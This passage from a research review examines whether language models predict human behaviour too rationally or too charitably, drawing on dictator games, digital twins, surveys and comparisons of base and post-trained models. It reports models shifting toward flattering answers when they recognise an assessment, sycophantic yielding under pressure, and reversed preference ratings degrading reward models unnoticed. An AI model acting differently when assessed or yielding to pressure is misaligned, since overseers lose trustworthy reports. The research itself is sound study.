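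On six questions about preferences like these, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 answered one as most people do, and Claude 3 Opus answered four. On ten questions about probability and evidence, more advanced models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Models therefore don't become more rational in every way as they improve. The study appeared in January 2026, but the models it tested are about as old as those Liu and colleagues tested.

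*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested more recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 12 models chose between a standard and a premium version of products such as kitchen knives. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. All the models chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested pleasure, as people do. Even paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account affected their choices, although the product was the same.

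These models' choices were therefore not purely rational, but they only partly resembled those of human shoppers. According to the theory Sun and colleagues were testing, a shopper who sees a purchase as a treat cares more about quality and less about price. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. The researchers compared the models with this theory and with earlier findings about shoppers, not with people answering the same questions.

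None of these newer studies had models predict which gambles people would take, so they don't show whether current models still overestimate people's rationality.

### Predicting particular people

A *digital twin* is a language model that uses a real person's earlier answers to answer new questions as that person would. If models predict people poorly because their answers reflect a generic person, hundreds of facts about a real one should help.

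Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. For each outcome, they checked whether people who scored higher had twins that also scored higher.

The average correlation was 0.20. Models given only a person's demographic details, such as age, income and religion, reached 0.15, and models given no information about the person reached 0.08. The main results came from GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not raise the correlation. The highest correlation for any version was 0.23.

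Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- The twins' answers varied too little from one person to the next.
- The twins relied too much on demographic stereotypes.
- They were more accurate for some groups, such as people with more education and higher incomes.
- They leaned towards certain opinions, including favourable views of technology.
- They were too rational and too well informed.

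For example, the twins showed near-perfect knowledge in studies where their human counterparts did not. They also did not show the compromise effect, in which people prefer an option because it is between two extremes.

People often stick with whatever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed this bias strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, so they had probably learned the published result rather than the habit behind it. The same could be true of the models that gave human-like answers to Bini and colleagues' questions, since some of those questions are famous.

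The fourth distortion is more relevant to self-justification. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and trustworthy, and seemed more likely to give socially desirable answers. But the twins were answering survey questions, not predicting how often people cheat or break promises. Many of the study's other outcomes were also attitudes or intentions, such as whether someone would share an article, so the study mostly measures how much the twins' answers differ from what people say.

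Records of past behavior may be more useful than a long questionnaire. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, had one model read what people did in earlier economic games, along with any messages and survey answers, and score them on traits that might matter. Another model used the scores to simulate games with new rules, and the researchers compared the results with those of new human players. The simulations were more accurate with a single well-chosen trait than with no description or a general-purpose one. Adding more traits brought no clear benefit, and profiles from one type of game sometimes worsened predictions about another type. The study tried to match the overall pattern of results, which is easier than predicting what each person will do.

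### Predicting players who are greedy or cautious

*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can use motives to predict behaviour. Models predicted the moves of players whose motives included greed and risk aversion, and the best models were nearly as accurate as people.

People improved by working out each player's motives, while the models were no more accurate in later rounds than in earlier ones. In a second game, people could recognise a player's motives and use them to predict what the same player would do in a new situation, but the models could not.

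A model can therefore predict people's behavior fairly well without identifying each person's motives, perhaps by relying on what players usually do in such games. These predictions may fail when circumstances change, as in the invented example when the charity stopped asking.

People rarely admit to greed, so these models could allow for at least one discreditable motive. Accuracy close to the human level does not show whether their remaining errors made players look too generous, too greedy or neither.

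### Rational is not the same as respectable

The examples of the gambles, the sweets and the kitchen knives do not involve a discreditable motive. Nobody needs to hide a preference for a guaranteed $5. A model that predicts people will choose the better gamble overestimates how well they pursue their goal, but not how noble that goal is.

Rationality and morality are separate traits. To test whether models expect people to be more admirable than they are, researchers need situations in which acting admirably requires a sacrifice and the calculation is easy. The dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, is a good example because a player who cares only about money can see without arithmetic that keeping all of it is best.

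For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) collected the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's instructions and had it estimate how 1,000 people from the experiment's country would behave. In one experiment, an American participant found ten $1 bills in an envelope and could anonymously keep as many as she liked. GPT-4 predicted that 200 of the 1,000 people would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave it all.

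In the 94 experiments that used the standard game, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42.4 percent of their money on average. They actually gave 30.6 percent. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 of these experiments, the researchers could also compare the full range of choices:

| Share of the money given | GPT-4's prediction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
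| Half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

In eight experiments, the dictator could take some of the other player's money as well as give. On average, people took money, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give it. This is the clearest case in which a model's prediction was too flattering about an act people would not want to admit.

In six more experiments, the dictator could transfer either everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. When the generous option was to "boost" the other player, 5 percent of people chose it. When the generous option was to not "steal", 29 percent did. GPT-4 predicted 36.8 and 55 percent. It correctly predicted that the word "steal" would make people more generous, but it greatly overestimated their generosity in both cases.

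A later version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), used 106 sets of instructions and found the same optimism in GPT-4o, the model that overestimated people's rationality when it predicted their gambles.

In the dictator game, the two errors have opposite effects on predicted giving. GPT-4o predicted too much giving, but it would have predicted too little if it had simply imagined people as calculating and selfish. Its expectations fit someone who is both sensible and kind, which is roughly how people present themselves when they explain their own choices. They also agree with Wu and Dreher's finding that models attribute more concern for others to a whistleblower than people do.

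Uncertainty could also explain some of the apparent optimism in the dictator results. A model that spread its predictions evenly over the possible choices would predict that people give away half their money on average. Real people give less than half, so any hedging towards the middle of the scale looks like optimism. GPT-4 correctly predicted that many people would give nothing and many would split equally, but some of its error could still come from hedging. A game in which nearly everyone is generous would help to separate hedging from optimism, because hedging would then make the predictions too pessimistic.

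Capraro and colleagues also compared GPT-4's forecasts with how people behaved, not with people's forecasts, so GPT-4 may have been no more optimistic than an ordinary person would be.

When models play such games themselves, the results are more mixed. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player would offer very little and expect the other to accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that some models came close to this, some behaved like people, and some offered more than half.

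Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of open models play games in which they could contribute to a common pool. Eight of the 11 models with usable results contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people by the end. In a different game, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Behaviour that depends so much on the layout of a prompt is weak evidence of a view of human nature. The models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

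Conversations between simulated people are more consistently positive. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found that group chats written by eight models were more positive and more repetitive than human ones. People who are polite in a chat can still be selfish with money, so this is only indirect evidence about how models expect people to behave.

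### Cheating and discrimination

Keeping $10 from a stranger is only mildly discreditable, so cheating would be a better test. Researchers can already measure it by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but if far more people report the best-paid number than chance would predict, some of them must have lied. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a large review by Gerlach and colleagues that put the rate of cheating at about 50 percent across several common experiments of this kind.

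No published study seems to have asked models to predict these rates. Such a study would cost little, and hedging would be less of a problem than in the dictator game because the true figure is near the middle of the scale. A model that predicted 20 percent would be too optimistic, and hedging towards the middle could not explain its error.

There is slightly more evidence on discrimination. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had a model predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from economics, which measure how people behave in real settings. The model was right 78 percent of the time, but was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These errors do not necessarily flatter people, since a model could predict too much discrimination as well as too little.

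Text about discrimination may even correct the flattering picture that employers give of their own motives. Employers hardly ever write that they rejected someone because of her race or sex, but researchers and journalists have written a great deal about experiments with matched job applicants. A model could learn from that writing that employers often discriminate, and still treat each employer's claim that he was looking for experience as true.

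The foreman experiment, in which the better-educated candidate was sometimes the man and sometimes the woman, could test for this. Researchers would have a model predict, for each version, whom people would hire and which qualification they would call more important. If the model predicted that the choices would change but the stated criteria would stay the same, it would account for the bias but still treat the reasons people give as their real ones.

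## Whether the lean toward respectable motives comes from text or from later training

GPT-4 overestimated how much money people give away in the dictator game, and the models that Wu and Dreher tested attributed more concern for others to a whistleblower than people did. Companies had already trained all these models to be assistants, so the models' answers can't show whether the flattering picture of people came from the text they first learned from or from this later training.

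### Four explanations and what they predict

Self-justifying text might be enough on its own to produce the lean toward respectable motives. If a base model already predicts that donors act out of care for sick children, the final model will too, unless post-training changes that.

The lean could also come from raters, who may prefer "she was being kind" to "she couldn't think how to refuse" because it is nicer to read. If it does, the base model should lean very little, and the lean should grow when the model is trained on ratings.

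The lean could instead be part of the character that the model learns to play as an assistant. A courteous, fair-minded person doesn't suggest that a stranger reported fraud out of spite. In that case, the lean should appear as soon as the model trains on example answers, before it trains on people's ratings, and it should weaken when the model writes in someone else's voice.

Finally, the way researchers question models may produce the lean. Any model may agree with statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing" when given a list of them.

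| Explanation | Base model | Post-trained version | What should weaken the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justifying text | Already leans | Leans about as much | Different training text |
| Agreeable raters | Leans little | Leans more after training on ratings | Different raters |
| Assistant character | Leans little | Leans more from the first example answers | Speaking for someone else |
| Question wording | Leans under some wordings | Leans under the same wordings | Rewording the question |

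Several of these explanations could be true at once. Raters have read the same fundraising pages the model was trained on, so they may mark the flattering answer as accurate, not just pleasant. Post-training can also strengthen a tendency the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models (2026)* found an example in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The parts of the network that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer already existed in the base model, and the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect after post-training.

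A base model's training text is also no longer purely human writing. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases (2026)* found that base models, except for one Qwen model, almost never followed misleading cues such as a suggested answer. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter the model's training text and write some of it. This may not explain the exception, but it means a lean toward respectable motives in a recent base model could have come from an older assistant.

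### Models that recognise a personality test

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports early evidence that models give more flattering answers when they can tell they are being assessed. The researchers gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, it scored 3.25 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism. With 20 items at a time, the scores were 4.20 and 2.02. Across five traits, its scores moved toward the desirable end by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

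Newer and larger models generally shifted more. Going from one item to ten moved Llama 2 by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98. The shift was 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4.

Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its answers toward socially desirable ones about as much as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only a single item. The shift therefore doesn't depend on the model matching its earlier answers within a batch. Reversing the wording of the items cut GPT-4's shift by about half, so some of it came from a tendency to agree with statements.

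This fits several of the explanations. People flatter themselves on questionnaires, and a model that recognises a questionnaire may answer as people do. The larger effect in newer models doesn't identify the cause either, because those models differ from older ones in text, size and post-training together. Salecha and colleagues did not test base models, and they called for research on both training data and preference training. The models in their study were also describing themselves, which is different from judging why other people act.

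### Rewording the question for simulated respondents

A model that plays a survey respondent comes closer to describing other people. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three post-trained models answer questions from a 2020 American election survey. For each of 5,441 simulated respondents, the prompt described a person, such as a 43-year-old man who is slightly liberal and does not attend church. The researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the real respondents' answers.

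Nine questions had an answer that people would generally see as more acceptable, such as spending more to help people afford health insurance. All three models leaned toward these answers more than the real respondents did. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum, the average lean was 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so part of the lean could be political. The left-right divide was weak on only two questions, those about drug addiction and gender roles. GPT-4.1-mini leaned clearly toward the acceptable answer on drug addiction (0.30) and very slightly away from it on gender roles (−0.05). If the real respondents also made their answers sound more acceptable, the models were even further from people's private opinions.

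The researchers then tried several ways of rewording the prompts:

- Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, was the most reliable. It reduced the average distance from the real answers, in either direction, from 0.314 to 0.250 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.198 to 0.155 for GPT-4.1-mini. It did not reliably help Llama 3.1 70B.
- Adding more neutral language to some questions helped in some cases and hurt in others.
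- Reversing the questions gave inconsistent results and made the average distance larger for all three models.
- Telling the model to value logic and objectivity made GPT-4.1-mini worse, by 0.042.
- Promising that nobody would judge the answers, and asking for sincerity, made GPT-4.1-mini worse by 0.065.

The last result is the most surprising. Survey researchers use such promises to make people more candid, but GPT-4.1-mini moved further toward the acceptable answers. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning honesty and judgement may draw attention to the assessment. That would fit the personality-test results, but they did not test it.

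They also give three possible reasons why asking about "this respondent" helps. It may make the prompt look less like a test, make the model less likely to agree with the user, or lead the model to predict how a population would answer instead of playing a role. The improvement therefore shows that wording affects the size of the lean, but it doesn't show where the lean comes from.

This kind of wording cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4 overestimated how much people would give in the dictator game even though the prompts asked about other people.

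Models may also judge their users too kindly. *PACIFIC (2026)* had a model infer people's personality traits from their stated preferences. It recognised high scores perfectly, but its accuracy on low scores, such as low openness in someone who prefers routine, was 0 to 40 percent. The paper attributes this to training on human ratings, which may have taught the model to treat a low score as a criticism. I'm not convinced, because one of the five traits is neuroticism, for which a high score is less flattering than a low one. A model that answered "high" too often would make the same mistakes.

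### Base models and their post-trained versions

The obvious test is to ask a base model and its post-trained version about the same person's motives. Wu and Shi tried this with Gemma 4 12B and the story of Dr Bauer, the physician who learns of a colleague's fraud, but the base model's ratings varied too little with the text for the comparison to mean much. When a short text stated someone's motive outright, the base model rated that motive only about half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than when the text stated an opposite one. For the post-trained version, the difference was about two and a half points.

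Wu and Shi learned more by comparing the post-trained model's ratings with its internal activity. They wrote 280 short texts about everyday events, each stating a motive, and used them to train a *probe* for each motive. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, in this case to estimate how strongly they represent a motive. The researchers then put the probe readings and the ratings on a common scale, where 0 is the level for texts stating the opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts stating the motive itself. These are the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the hospital:

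| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The two columns did not reliably differ for self-interest or hostility. The model attributed little malice to Dr Bauer, and the probes also found little. But it rated duty and helpfulness well above what the probes found. It even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of characters whose sense of duty the text stated outright.

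The missing malice and the added virtue in the charitable picture may therefore have different origins. The missing malice could come from text. Internal readings for hostility were no higher in the base model than in the post-trained version, so there is no sign that post-training removed an earlier suspicion. However, the comparison covers only two layers of the network. The added virtue is easier to attribute to raters or to the assistant's character, since it seems to enter between the internal representation and the answer. Wu and Shi say their measurements can't show where it comes from. A probe can also miss things, because it detects only what it learned from its training texts.

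In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) directly compared base and post-trained models on social desirability, though not on motives. They gave each of four surveys to about 500 people and to 11 models, including five pairs of base and post-trained versions. In one survey, respondents imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. The table shows how ratings for some applicants differed, on a five-point scale, from those for men who are not trans (first two rows) and heterosexual applicants (third row).

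| Applicant | People | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman | −0.21 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Trans man | −0.20 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gay applicant | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

The base model reproduced people's prejudices almost exactly, but the post-trained version showed none of them. Anyone who used the post-trained answers to predict how landlords behave would underestimate their prejudice.

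The pattern was less clear in the other pairs. Mistral's base model already favoured trans applicants, by 0.17 points for women and 0.09 for men, and its post-trained version favoured them slightly less. Base models often failed to give a usable answer, so their results rest on fewer responses.

Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger approved answers learned in post-training. On separate questions that the text did not give enough information to answer, the post-trained models still tended to choose stereotyped answers when they guessed. This suggests that the models had learned to treat named groups favourably without losing the stereotypes, but the researchers did not train any models to test this explanation.

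### Predicting what players do next

The largest comparison, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), used 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and an aligned one, to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, two players bargained over money. In another, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons.

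The format of the prompt does not explain this. Base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical plain text. In bargaining and negotiation, they also won under all ten wordings the researchers could test, including instructions to predict what a human would do and instructions to be selfish.

Shapira and colleagues argue that raters reward fair and cooperative answers, so post-trained models learn to predict behaviour that people approve of and miss bluffing and retaliation. This is close to the claim that post-training makes models too charitable, but the results don't establish that claim because a correlation only measures whether predictions rise and fall with people's decisions. A model could score perfectly even if it greatly overestimated everyone's generosity, or score badly because it predicted too much retaliation.

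Post-trained models also did better in simpler settings, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing only her own. This standard is based on self-interested players, so post-training did not simply make the models expect more kindness. It may have taught them textbook answers, which describe people fairly well in one-round games.

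### Which part of post-training

Post-training has several stages, and a lean that came from raters should grow at a different stage from one that came with the assistant's character. *Deep and shallow biases in language models (2026)* measured bias at each stage of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions. Overall bias was 17.8 percent in the base model, 35.8 percent after training on example answers, 46.2 percent after training on preferences and 51.5 percent after training on tasks that a program can check. The paper did not measure bias about motives, and the base model needed a different prompt format, which could explain part of the first increase. Testing the same versions on the whistleblower story or the dictator game would help separate the two explanations.

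The expectation that people are rational probably has a separate source. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave risky choices to 20 models and 360 people. The leading reasoning models behaved almost like a calculator of average winnings, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Neither kind of model closely matched people's choices, and the best match, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 0.42.

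Training for mathematical reasoning seemed to cause the difference between the conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5 7B behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical variant behaved like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of preference training or of the later reinforcement learning. Because the reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo 3 7B start from the same base model, the researchers suggest that the two may begin to differ during training on example answers.

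The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the models made their own choices instead of predicting other people's. Still, if training on mathematics makes models treat people as calculating, that tendency need not come from self-justifying text or agreeable raters.

### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Raters could make a model charitable only if they preferred charitable answers fairly consistently. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) tested whether raters hold firm preferences by adapting Johansson and Hall's trick with photographs of faces. Fifty people read questions with two AI answers each and picked the better answer. Four times, each person then saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and was asked to explain why they had chosen it.

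Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. Many of their explanations fitted the swapped text. One person had picked an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the person praised the other answer for accurate information about the brightest objects in the sky, although that answer also called Lucifer a planet. Other explanations still described the answer the person had originally chosen, and some were too vague to match to either. In all, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

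The swap came after the choice, so it doesn't prove that the choices were careless. In ordinary rating work, the company records the rater's choice without swapping anything. Better evidence of instability is that participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

Replacing people with models does not clearly help. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. When openly pressured to change their minds, the models typically gave in about 91 percent of the time.

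Wu also deliberately reversed some of the ratings and trained models on them to predict raters' preferences. Reversing about 16 percent of the ratings for a small model, or 33 percent for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The usual accuracy measure fell much less, so a company might not notice.

This shows that ratings can be unstable, but not that they favor respectable motives. Random rating errors would weaken whatever a model learns from raters, including any preference for kind explanations. Researchers could test for this preference by asking raters to choose between a flattering and an unflattering explanation of the same act, both equally clear and plausible, but Wu did not do this.

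### Experiments that change the text

Training similar models on different text is the surest way to find out how self-justifying text affects them. Some experiments come close to this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* separated the effects of pretraining, later training data and chance on 32 cognitive biases, and concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and later training modifies them. But these biases are errors of judgement, and a model could have any of them without favouring respectable explanations of people's motives.

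*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them (2026)* studies a process closer to how self-justification might work. When a donor writes "I couldn't bear to think of those children", a model might infer that people in general give out of compassion, though the donor doesn't claim this. After training on first-person reactions, six models shifted 14 to 23 points toward the underlying beliefs on kinds of test items the training had not covered.

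*Social Priors (2026)* changed what models learned about how people treat each other by training them on descriptions of an antisocial world. Such text is also gloomy, and its tone alone might make a model less trusting. The study therefore trained other models on accounts of illness, bad weather and other misfortunes that nobody had caused. An effect that appears only after the antisocial text must come from its descriptions of people. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* varied the text at an earlier stage, during pretraining, but that text was about AI.

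None of these experiments isolates the effect of self-justifying text, and no published study seems to have done so. Such a study would train two base models on accounts of the same events, one with the participants' own explanations and the other with explanations based on measured causes. A donor in the second set might write that she gave because a colleague stood at her desk and asked. The two sets would need to match in tone, and both models would then need the same post-training. If both models predicted the same amount of giving in the dictator game, self-justification in the text would be an unlikely source of the lean. If only the model trained on people's own explanations predicted too much giving, researchers could compare its predictions before and after post-training to see how much post-training had added.
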